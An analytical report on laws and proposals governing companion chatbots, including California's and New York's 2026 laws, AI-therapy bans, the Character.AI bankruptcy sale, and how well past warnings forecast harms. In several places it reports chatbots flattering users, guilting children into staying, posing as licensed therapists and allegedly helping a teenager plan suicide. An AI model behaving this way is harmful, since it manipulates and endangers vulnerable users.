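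California passed its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in response to deaths among teenagers. Senators introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, and Adam Raine's death that April drew more attention to it, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. When companies knew a user was a child, they had to disclose that the chatbot was an AI, remind the child of this and suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People could sue if they could show that a violation had injured them, according to TechInformed.

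Children's advocates were unimpressed with the law. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry lobbying, The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI chatbots* reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill at the same time because he feared it would effectively ban the products for minors.

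Less than a year later, on 10 September 2026, he signed a law that revived parts of it. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version lists the state's Chamber of Commerce among the opponents. But OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

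*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a law that requires chatbot companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, publish a safety policy and submit to independent audits. For children, the chatbot's long-term memory and notifications must be off by default. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent romantic role play, excessive flattery and messages that isolate a child from family and friends. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

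If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher describes notifying parents as compulsory, but on Eichen and Leong's reading the company can choose, which matters to a child who is in danger because of a parent.

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans twelve kinds of behaviour when a companion chatbot talks with someone under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person, has emotions or opinions, or has an actual relationship with the child. The law also bans flattery, sexually explicit material and encouragement to keep secrets. The attorney general can sue for damages and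 ask a court to shut the chatbot down.

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, to guilt them into staying. It is less clear that New York's list covers hinting that there is more to say, the tactic De Freitas and colleagues found most effective.

| | California's SB 1119 | New York's law |
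|---|---|---|
| Main method | Risk assessments, reasonable measures and audits | A list of banned behaviour |
| Memory | Off by default for children | No use of personal matters from a previous session or from more than 12 hours before |
| Who can sue | The state and, for some violations, families | The attorney general |
| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

California's method lets a company show that it was careful, but its paperwork can pass an audit while children still get harmful replies. Under New York's method, compliance depends on the replies themselves. Neither law applies yet, so there is no evidence about which protects children better. A useful test would be to send the same messages from simulated child accounts in both states, before and after each law starts to apply.

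China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 that combine several of these safeguards. Companies offering human-like AI services would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before providing emotional companionship to a child, and have a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide. The last requirement goes well beyond providing a helpline number, and a service as large as ChatGPT would need an enormous staff to meet it.

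### Vague terms, free speech and age checks

Critics of New York's law think companies can't tell what it forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In one of the forum's examples, cited by Brinsa, a chatbot that writes "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be encouraging a child or illegally flattering one. In another, a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a peanut candy bar the next, and the law's rule on memory could stop the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child.

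The peanut example shows a real defect, which the legislature could fix with an exception for safety. Flattery is a harder problem, because praise becomes flattery when it is undeserved, and a regulator can't easily judge that from a transcript. The law also refers to what a chatbot does "at any point" in a conversation, so one unexpected reply might be a violation, and no developer can guarantee every sentence a language model produces. California's standard of reasonable measures is fairer in this respect, though it is no more precise about where praise becomes excessive.

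The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that New York's vague wording raises First Amendment problems and might lead companies to restrict tutoring and homework help. Courts have not decided how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's output, and the Garcia case was settled before a higher court could consider the question. Of these rules, a requirement to disclose plain facts, such as that the user is talking to a machine, is probably the easiest to defend, and a ban on expressing opinions to teenagers, which New York's list seems to include, is probably the hardest.

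Rules for children also require companies to know which users are children. California relies mainly on phones and computers, which will collect the user's age at set-up and pass an age bracket to each app. This does not work for chatbots opened in a web browser. For those, Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow rules the attorney general proposed in May, which allow face scans and government identity documents but not the user's word alone.

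Ambrose objects that age checks inconvenience adults and make companies collect more personal information. The objection is stronger for companion chatbots than for most products, since many people confide in them because they can do so anonymously. The signal from the phone avoids much of this problem and resembles the flag for children's devices that Ambrose recommends. The main difference is that Ambrose would leave setting the flag to parents, while California wants an age for every account.

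Determined teenagers will get around some of these checks. When Britain began to enforce age checks for pornography in July 2025, downloads of apps that make users appear to be in another country rose sharply. Companies may also find it simpler to shut children out, since California's law exempts those that do from most of its other duties. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for minors. Some parents would welcome that result, but Newsom cited it as his reason for the 2025 veto.

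### Limits on AI therapy

Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that machines should not provide therapy. Illinois largely adopted that rule in August 2025, with a law that lets only licensed professionals provide therapy and bars them from delegating therapeutic conversations or decisions to an AI. They may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, for keeping records of sessions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. A few weeks earlier, Nevada had banned companies from presenting an AI as able to provide mental health care. Earlier that year, the American Psychological Association had warned federal regulators about chatbots that posed as therapists, citing the cases of two teenagers.

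According to Tobey and colleagues, at least eight states now have separate laws on AI and mental health: Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Several of the companion laws also prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed therapists, and Colorado extends this ban to other professions, including dietitians and lawyers. In Connecticut, companies may not offer minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably provide mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

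These laws put part of Weizenbaum's conclusion into practice, but not for his main reason. Legislators were worried about unqualified advice and false credentials, and would presumably relax the rules if machine therapy proved safe, whereas Weizenbaum opposed it even if it cured people. The bans on false credentials are easy to justify, because a chatbot that claims to have a licence misleads patients about a fact they rely on.

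Illinois's broader ban is harder to defend on the evidence. No published results show that it has made patients safer, and it applies regardless of how well a program performs. A company could not offer Therabot to patients in Illinois as a standalone treatment, even though it has been tested in a trial and staff read its messages. People there can still talk to ChatGPT about their depression, as long as nobody sells it to them as therapy.

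## Safeguards that were proposed and not adopted

Illinois officially bars machines from therapy, but Weizenbaum wanted people to keep them out of much more. His proposal and six others are not generally in force today, although parts of some apply to children or in particular countries.

### Refusing whole uses

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that computer scientists should refuse two kinds of project. The first would replace a person with a computer in work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", which covers friendship as well as therapy. The second would have irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. His example of the second kind was speech recognition, which he feared would make it easy for governments to monitor telephone calls, and which is now on almost every phone.

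Joseph Weizenbaum appealed to scientists' consciences and did not ask for a law. That approach works only if nearly every laboratory stops, because one that continues can produce the technology for everybody else. McCarthy and Buchanan argued against him, and most of the field went on working.

Legislators came closest to his position with a Tennessee bill for the 2026 session, which would have made it a crime to train an AI to give emotional support or act as a companion, even to adults. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists the proposed offence as a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries at least 15 years in prison. No state has such a ban in force. Trials of companion chatbots have found little average effect on loneliness in either direction, so they are weak grounds for imprisoning programmers.

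Ghosh and colleagues make a milder proposal, that developers build more tools for particular tasks and stop treating a general chatbot as the natural form of AI. Users can't confide in a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. The proposal is relevant to companionship because most people who use AI for company use ChatGPT, where they can go from working on a spreadsheet to talking about a break-up without opening another app. No law encourages developers to separate these uses, and customers seem to like having one program for everything.

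### Pretended feelings

In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who was running Microsoft's consumer AI products, asked the industry to build AI that doesn't claim to have experiences, or feelings such as guilt and jealousy. Under such a rule, a chatbot could write "that sounds hard" but not "I missed you". New York's new law stops chatbots from claiming emotions, but only with minors. It doesn't cover old people, the main concern of Sparrow's argument about robot pets, though Sparrow did not draft a law.

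The rule against chatbots claiming feelings would need an exception for fiction, since characters in stories must be able to fall in love, and companion app companies would say that all their characters are fictional. The rule might also remove something that helps people. De Freitas and colleagues found that a warm companion relieved loneliness better than a formal assistant, but they did not test whether a chatbot can make people feel heard without claiming feelings. Until someone does, it would be reasonable to turn such claims off by default and let adults turn them on.

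The closest American rule for adults is Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human, which starts in 2027. The EU's AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques since February 2025, but only if they distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, a condition that a single "I missed you" from a chatbot would rarely meet.

### Evidence of safety before release

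In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex algorithms before their release, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. The FDA reviews a chatbot only if the company markets it for treating or diagnosing an illness, and by November 2025 it had authorised no generative AI product for mental health. A companion app marketed only for friendship avoids this review. The system is therefore hardest on companies that want to prove their product works, as Woebot's did.

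China comes nearest to requiring evidence of safety before release. Its final rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and make providers liable for violations, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, companies must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. But companies do these assessments themselves, so they are much weaker evidence than a clinical trial.

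A trial before release could also miss the worst harms. Suppose a chatbot causes a severe crisis in one user out of 10,000. Researchers would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and they still might not be able to tell that the chatbot had caused it. Therabot's trial gave the chatbot to about 106 people. Companies also change their chatbots every few months, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval.

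Releasing a chatbot in stages would work better. A company could give a new version to some users, compare their well-being with that of people still using the old one, and release it more widely only if nothing looked wrong. Chai's tests of what kept its users talking show that companies can run tests on that scale.

### Loyalty to the user

In the mid-2010s the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies should owe their users duties like those a doctor or lawyer owes a client. These companies, which he called "information fiduciaries", could charge for their services but could not use their users' confidences against them. In 2018 Senator Brian Schatz and 14 colleagues introduced the Data Care Act, which would have made loyalty to users a legal duty, but Congress has not passed it.

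Existing consumer law mostly bans deception, but a company can act against its customers' interests without deceiving them. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that pushed sponsored books still swayed most people when the books were clearly labelled as sponsored. Those labels would satisfy many advertising rules, but a duty of loyalty would forbid the chatbot from pushing a book unless it suited the reader.

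Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that these would conflict with a duty to users whenever profits depend on exploiting users. This describes the problem well but is a weak reason to reject the duty, since hospitals with shareholders employ doctors who must put patients first. They also worried that a vague duty would take the place of stronger rules, which is a more serious objection for companion chatbots. It's fairly clear what loyalty requires when a chatbot recommends a restaurant, but much less clear when a lonely man wants to talk to it for five hours every night.

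Some legislators have instead proposed rules on liability. The Future of Privacy Forum's survey includes measures in New York, Virginia and Washington that would bar companies from using their terms of service to escape liability for particular harms to minors.

### Limits on training for engagement

The first version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep companion chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines absorbing. This requirement would have protected adults as well as children. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and legislators removed the requirement before passing it. Later laws in California and New York restrict flattery, but only for children. China's draft of December 2025 included a ban on companies making dependence a design goal.

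A good rule about training is hard to write. A law could forbid companies to reward a model for longer conversations, as Chai did, but the flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn update came partly from thumbs-up ratings, which measure approval rather than time. Banning those ratings too would remove one way developers learn that an answer was useful. A narrower rule might require companies to ask a sample of users, weeks later, whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and to use the answers in training. That would take account of the finding by Kirk and colleagues that a friendly chatbot's appeal fades, and an auditor could check the records.

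American campaigners for wider limits on chatbots now have a common model bill, which Winters, Williams and Bouffard drafted for three advocacy groups in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). One group, Fairplay, wants companies to stop designing chatbots "for addiction and unhealthy emotional attachment". Legislators introduced the model bill in seven states this year. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in July, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026), which helped draft the model.

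### What the engineers recommended

By 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, had addressed many of these concerns in its guide *Ethically Aligned Design*. The chapter on emotional systems recommends that a machine built for intimacy should not manipulate its users unless they know about it and have opted in. It also recommends that designers avoid adding to users' isolation and study the effects of emotional nudges before deploying them. Under its recommendations, a notice should warn buyers of side effects, such as attachment to the machine or strain on their relationships with people.

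The guidance met little opposition because nobody had to follow it. The IEEE's 2024 standard on machines that imitate empathy is also voluntary. Few companies would adopt the opt-in voluntarily, given that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's influence by revealing its instructions. The notice about side effects would cost almost nothing. Its nearest legal equivalent is California's requirement to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

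### When a service closes or changes hands

People who owned a Moxie or had a partner on Replika could do little when the company closed down or changed the product. A company's duty to these users might include giving them advance notice, letting them export or delete their conversations, and requiring any buyer of the company to keep the promises it made to them when they confided in the companion. European consumer law already requires companies to give notice if they make a digital service noticeably worse, and lets customers cancel free of charge, but that is little use to someone who wants the old companion back. China's 2025 draft called for advance notice when a service closes.

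In the United States, the most detailed proposal came from state attorneys general after Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale. The company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It reported 12 million users who averaged 120 minutes a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

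The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They include conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, and Character.AI had given risk scores to users it flagged. Jones recalls in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) that when consumer groups tested one such character, it told them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me".

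In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.ai and its users' data. The draft contract that the company filed on 5 November contained none of them, as Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Eleven days later the company filed a signed contract with a buyer named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. According to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), the company now made some promises about consent, age checks and minors, but these would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent.

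The company argued that its privacy policy permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The policy also included the statement "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Companies often include both provisions because they treat selling a whole business as different from selling data. Users who confided in a "therapist" chatbot are unlikely to have noticed the distinction.

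American law has one safeguard for when a bankrupt company tries to sell customer data: a privacy ombudsman, who advises the bankruptcy court and can recommend conditions but can't impose them. Congress provided for the role after the bankrupt toy retailer Toysmart tried in 2000 to sell a customer list it had promised never to share. The judge in the Character.AI case at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but had ordered the appointment of one by mid-November. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the data privacy expert Lucy Thompson was appointed.

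On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms, keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale, and attach conditions to protect users. They pointed out that the buyer could resell the data and ignore requests to delete it. The judge allowed Smirks and Pangs to open the bidding but required the company to name its backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

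Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's consumer platform. The company's statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the bid at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives a lower figure, which is probably the cash part of the same bid. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the technology. Character.ai said that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, but that adults' chats would move with the platform so that adults could keep using it.

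The court had not approved the sales by 5 December. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.

Leaving out the under-18 accounts only partly meets one of the states' main demands. The attorneys general also wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The exclusion misses the chats of a 19-year-old who confided in a chatbot at 15 and now has an adult's account, and some children will have lied about their age.

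When a companion company goes bankrupt, its adult users cannot keep both their privacy and their companion, because the companion survives only if their conversations go to the buyer. The company could ask each user in the app whether to transfer or delete them. But a buyer would presumably pay less for a platform whose users might leave or delete their histories, and creditors would then recover less. The company therefore has little reason to offer the choice unless a law or a judge requires it.

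### Why these proposals went no further

The table gives the nearest existing rule for each proposal and the most likely main obstacle.

| Proposal | Nearest existing rule | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing whole uses | Illinois's limits on AI therapy | Too little evidence of harm to justify a ban |
| No feigned emotion, even with adults | New York's ban for minors, from January 2027 | Doubt about the benefits, and free speech |
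| Evidence of safety before release | China's safety assessments | Cost, and the difficulty of detecting rare harms |
| Duty to act in the user's interest | Bans on deceiving consumers | Commercial interest, and vagueness |
| Limits on training for engagement | Limits on flattering children, from 2027 | Commercial interest |
| IEEE guidance | The IEEE's own voluntary standard | No enforcement |
| Duties when a service closes or changes | European rules on notice; the American privacy ombudsman | Little attention until companies failed |

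For decades, critics of conversational machines could not point to anyone who had been badly hurt. California passed its laws after families came forward about children who had died. This history explains the timing of the laws better than the choice of safeguards. Deaths and delusions among adults have also led to lawsuits, yet legislators wrote most of the stricter rules only for children.

Free-speech law helps explain why the United States has neither a general ban on feigned emotion in chatbots nor a general duty of loyalty for them. A court is more likely to accept limits on what a company's chatbot tells a child than on what it tells an adult who has chosen to listen. Supporters of regulation worry about this too. EPIC (2026) told Maryland senators in March that a chatbot bill before them was ineffective as drafted and would expose the state to "significant litigation risk", and Winters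 and colleagues wrote their model bill with industry lawsuits in mind. But free speech can't be the whole explanation, because the EU has neither rule and the First Amendment doesn't apply there.

Commercial interest is harder to test as an explanation because it fits almost any outcome. Companies opposed some of these rules, but OpenAI supported Adam's Law, which restricts how its chatbot may flatter children. OpenAI may have wanted to protect children, improve its reputation while facing lawsuits, or avoid stricter rules. The strongest evidence of commercial influence is that the limit on encouraging use was removed from SB 243, since it would have affected what companies earn from adults. But some legislators may have thought its wording was too vague.

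Good advice had so little effect because the codes that contained it were voluntary. Character.AI's limits on minors, for example, were voluntary, and the attorneys general feared that a new owner could reverse them. But this does not explain why legislators did not make the advice mandatory. The codes may have made laws seem less urgent, though there is little evidence that legislators reasoned this way.

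Some people find comfort in companions, and the long-term evidence is weak, so doubt about the benefits is a good reason to hesitate over banning companions or their displays of feeling. That doubt does not justify doing nothing about closures, since hardly anyone argues that users are better off without notice or a say in what happens to their conversations. The bankruptcy court could require both as conditions of the sale of Character.AI, without a new law. But the contract signed in November required an order that put no obligations on the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, beyond those it had accepted, so strict conditions might drive it away. The platform would then go to the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, if it was willing to accept the conditions.

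## How good were the warnings as forecasts?

Critics described several of these harms decades before any law dealt with them, but most of the warnings described the outcome only loosely. A forecast needs an outcome that somebody can check, a date and ideally a probability. None of the eight warnings in the table below included a probability, and only the Sharkeys gave anything like a date.

The most recent of the eight comes from Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook or at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), they warned that chatbots could respond badly to people in danger. The last row of the table gives Colby's hopeful forecast for comparison.

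Scoring the warnings requires deciding in hindsight what would have counted as each one coming true. "Happened" means good evidence shows the outcome in at least some users, and "partly" means the evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. The lag is the time from the warning to the first good evidence, so the harm itself may have started earlier.

| Source and date | Claim | What would count | Verdict in December 2026 | Lag |
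|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, 1966 | People credit programs with understanding they lack | Users attribute insight to a program that has none | Happened | None, as he had already seen it |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Brief use of a simple program causes delusional thinking in normal people | Healthy people hold on to a false belief, against the evidence, after a short conversation | Not so far | No clear case in 50 years |
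| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Machine therapy degrades patients' self-image | A machine's patients see themselves as less human than a therapist's patients do | Cannot be tested on present evidence | Unknown |
| The Sparrows, 2006 | Robots replace human care | Care homes with robots employ fewer carers | Not so far | No clear case in 20 years |
| The Sharkeys, 2010 | Robot nannies damage attachment | Children whom robots mostly bring up form insecure bonds | Not so far | No such robots in 16 years |
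| Turkle, 2011 | Companions displace people | Users see less of other people because of the machine | Partly | 15 years |
| Fogg, 1998; Scheutz, 2011 | Companies exploit people's trust in machines and bonds with them | Companies profit from attachment at the user's expense | Partly | 27 and 14 years |
| Dinan and colleagues, 2021 | Programs mishandle people in crisis | A program in public use gives a harmful reply to someone at risk | Happened | None for phone assistants, 2 years for newer chatbots |
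| Colby and colleagues, 1966 | One system handles several hundred patients an hour, with therapists still involved | A program handles that many and they get better | Partly | 51 years |

### What the verdicts depend on

The two warnings that clearly came true described problems that had already occurred. Weizenbaum had watched people overrate ELIZA before he wrote about it, and Dinan and colleagues cited earlier tests in which phone assistants gave dangerous replies. Pointing these problems out was useful when few people were paying attention, but it took a different skill from predicting them.

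Weizenbaum also made a prediction in the 1966 paper that was more cautious than his later ones. He wrote that a speaker would not defend the illusion of being understood "against all odds". If the replies became too hard to explain, the speaker's excuses would grow until they contradicted one another, and the speaker would decide that the other party was not so clever after all. ELIZA's users could reach that point quickly because the program soon wrote something absurd. A current chatbot can make sense for months, so the conversation itself may never break the illusion.

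Weizenbaum's 1976 claim about delusion fails because it specified that the exposure was "extremely short" and the people were "quite normal". The documented cases mostly involve long conversations, and many of the people were already vulnerable. Without those two details, the verdict would be "partly", with a lag of about 49 years, so a loose paraphrase can make the claim look more accurate than it was.

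His claim about self-image has a similar problem. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes the 1976 book as arguing that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards "an ever more mechanistic image of himself". An effect that only strengthens an existing trend is especially hard to isolate. A trial could test the narrower claim about patients, but nobody has run one.

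The Sparrows thought care homes would cut staff if robots could do the work, and the Sharkeys thought children would suffer if robots mostly brought them up. Neither condition has been met, so their reasoning could still be right. The Japanese nursing homes that employed more carers are only weak evidence against the Sparrows.

A warning can also prove wrong because people heed it and prevent the harm. That probably doesn't explain most of these failures, since hardly any of the safeguards critics wanted were in force before 2025. Robot nannies, for example, are absent because nobody could build one, not because laws prevented it.

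The optimists did no better on timing. According to 99% Invisible, Woebot gained 50,000 users in its first five days, or more than 400 an hour, which matches the figure Colby and colleagues gave half a century earlier. They were also right that therapists would keep their jobs, but the average benefit in trials of such programs has been small.

### The risk lists of 2021

Two lists of risks that researchers drew up in 2021, the year before ChatGPT, come closest to dated forecasts. They contain no deadlines, but they concern a particular kind of program at a particular time, so they can be compared with what followed.

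Dinan and colleagues named three ways that chatbots trained on large collections of real conversations could go wrong. The "instigator effect" occurs when the program itself produces harmful content. Their example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and soon shut down for its offensive messages. The "yea-sayer effect" occurs when the program agrees with something harmful that the user has written. They also called this the "ELIZA effect", because ELIZA repeated people's own words back to them. They were not using the term for the belief that a program understands. Microsoft's Zo had shown the yea-sayer effect when it sympathised with a user who wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work.

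The third is the "impostor effect", in which a program gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. In an earlier study they cite, a participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain, and asked how many drinks would be safe that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock. The participant concluded that it was fine to drink until ten, a mistake the researchers judged could be fatal.

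Most of Dinan and colleagues' examples of harmful agreement concerned sexism and racism, but they also warned that a chatbot might agree with a user who wrote about self-harm. They thought the danger could be greater because people are unusually open with chatbots about their mental health, and they knew of little research on the problem. Four years later, Adam Raine's parents alleged that ChatGPT had gone further than agreeing with their son and had helped him plan his suicide.

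They also imagined a companion that "always tells people what they most want to hear", even if this reinforced an addictive pattern, and asked whether the law should treat it like a drug. Like Turkle, they feared that such a companion could leave people less willing to put up with other people's limited patience. They also wrote that a companion might comfort millions of people and harm a handful. That was one of the better forecasts of the present situation, in which the average effects in trials are mild but the worst cases have been severe.

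Dinan and colleagues were less successful in explaining the cause of harmful agreement. They attributed it mainly to poor understanding of context, so they recommended programs that understand language better and can recognise danger. Chatbots now understand far more, but they can still agree with a user whose meaning they follow exactly. Sycophancy has remained a problem because training on human approval rewards it.

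Their complaint about testing was more accurate. Developers judged chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, and none of the usual methods measured safety. OpenAI still had no specific test for sycophancy in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, described 21 risks and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". Under harms from conversation, they marked only the promotion of stereotypes as observed, for example by giving an obedient assistant a woman's name. They anticipated that people would rely too much on human-like programs, that programs would exploit users' trust, and that criminals would use them for more convincing scams.

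| Risk that Weidinger and colleagues anticipated | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| People rely on human-like programs for things they can't safely do, such as psychotherapy | Happened, though nobody knows how often it does harm |
| Programs exploit trust to obtain private information or influence people | Partly. Experiments show the influence, but less is known about ordinary use |
| Language models make scams more effective by keeping up a conversation with the victim | Happened at least in part. Scammers use them widely, but the extra losses are unknown |

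Weidinger and colleagues illustrated each risk with an invented exchange. In the over-reliance example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the program claims to be "a fully qualified CBT practitioner" (cognitive behaviour therapy). Chatbots have since posed as therapists, and several states have banned the practice. Although the exchange was only an illustration, few of the older warnings described a later event as closely.

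The lags for these two lists are two to four years, compared with 14 or more for Turkle, Fogg and Scheutz. But the task was easier, because the researchers knew the technology from the inside, and Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away. They also expected to have missed risks that would become apparent only with time.

A list of 21 risks will also contain some hits by luck. If each risk had only a 20% chance of coming true, independently of the others, about four would come true on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. The label "anticipated" meant only that more analysis was needed to establish how likely a risk was, so a reader in 2021 could not tell from it whether to worry more about scams or about misplaced trust in a chatbot therapist.

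### What nobody seems to have predicted

From Weizenbaum to Weidinger and colleagues, the critics mostly pictured purpose-built machines, such as computer therapists, robot pets, robot nannies or companions. None of them seems to have predicted that most people who use AI for company would use the same general assistant that helps them with spreadsheets. The defenders missed this too. It matters because a rule for companion products can easily fail to cover the product people confide in.

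The warnings also seem to have missed how much people would suffer when a company changed or withdrew a chatbot. Nobody described customers begging a company to bring back an old version of its software, or a court deciding what should happen to millions of private conversations when a companion chatbot company went bankrupt.

Nor did the critics of persuasion foresee that factual claims would do more than personal tailoring to change opinions.

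Fiction did better on some of this. In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man buys an operating system that begins by sorting his email and becomes his girlfriend. He later learns that it is in love with hundreds of other people, and finally it leaves, along with all the other operating systems like it. The film's writer, Spike Jonze, imagined both a general assistant that turns into a companion and the grief of losing one, a decade before either was common. The film can't count as a forecast, though, because it was a story, not a claim about what would really happen.

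### Why the record looks better than it is

The eight warnings in the table are well known or unusually relevant, and a random sample would probably have done worse, because people remember warnings that came true. Weizenbaum, for example, became much more famous after ChatGPT appeared, when journalists looked for someone who had predicted it. Nobody has collected all the warnings made about talking machines since 1966, including those in forgotten articles and speeches, so nobody can calculate what share were right.

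Vague claims also fit many outcomes. "Companions displace people" is true if a few heavy users see less of their friends, but false if it means that friendship is dying out. Words such as "may" and "could" make a warning even harder to disprove, because the warning isn't contradicted if the harm never comes.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do by the 1980s, a prediction 99% Invisible also mentions. Because he gave a date, anyone can see that he was wrong, which is part of why he looks more foolish than the critics, whose warnings were less precise.

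The mathematician Alan Turing made the best early forecast about conversational machines, though it was not a warning. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years computers would converse so well by text that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them from people after five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, which just met Turing's standard, though many researchers thought the disguise was a cheat. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that questioners who compared GPT-4.5 with a real person picked the program as the human 73% of the time. Turing's date was therefore 14 or 25 years too early, depending on which result one accepts. People can still dispute when his forecast came true, but because it was precise, it leaves far less to argue about than a warning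 such as "a certain danger lurks there".

Finally, everyone who scores the warnings now knows what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how knowing an outcome distorts judgement. He had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more predictable from the facts than people who had not been told.

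Dinan and colleagues used the "yea-sayer effect" to describe agreement with prejudice and self-harm, and they deserve credit only for the warning about self-harm. Someone who has read about chatbots and psychosis may make the same mistake here and see a prediction of psychosis in the term. A fairer method would be to give the original texts to people who know nothing of the later cases and ask them to write down what would count as success before looking at the evidence.

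### What a probability would have added

The usual way to score a forecast that has a probability is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

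Suppose that in 1976 a critic gave a 60% chance that conversational machines would do widespread harm by a certain year, while a sceptic gave a 10% chance. Suppose also that the harm had not occurred by 2000 but had by 2026.

| Forecaster | Probability | Score if the date was 2000 | Score if the date was 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Someone who always answers 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
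| Sceptic | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

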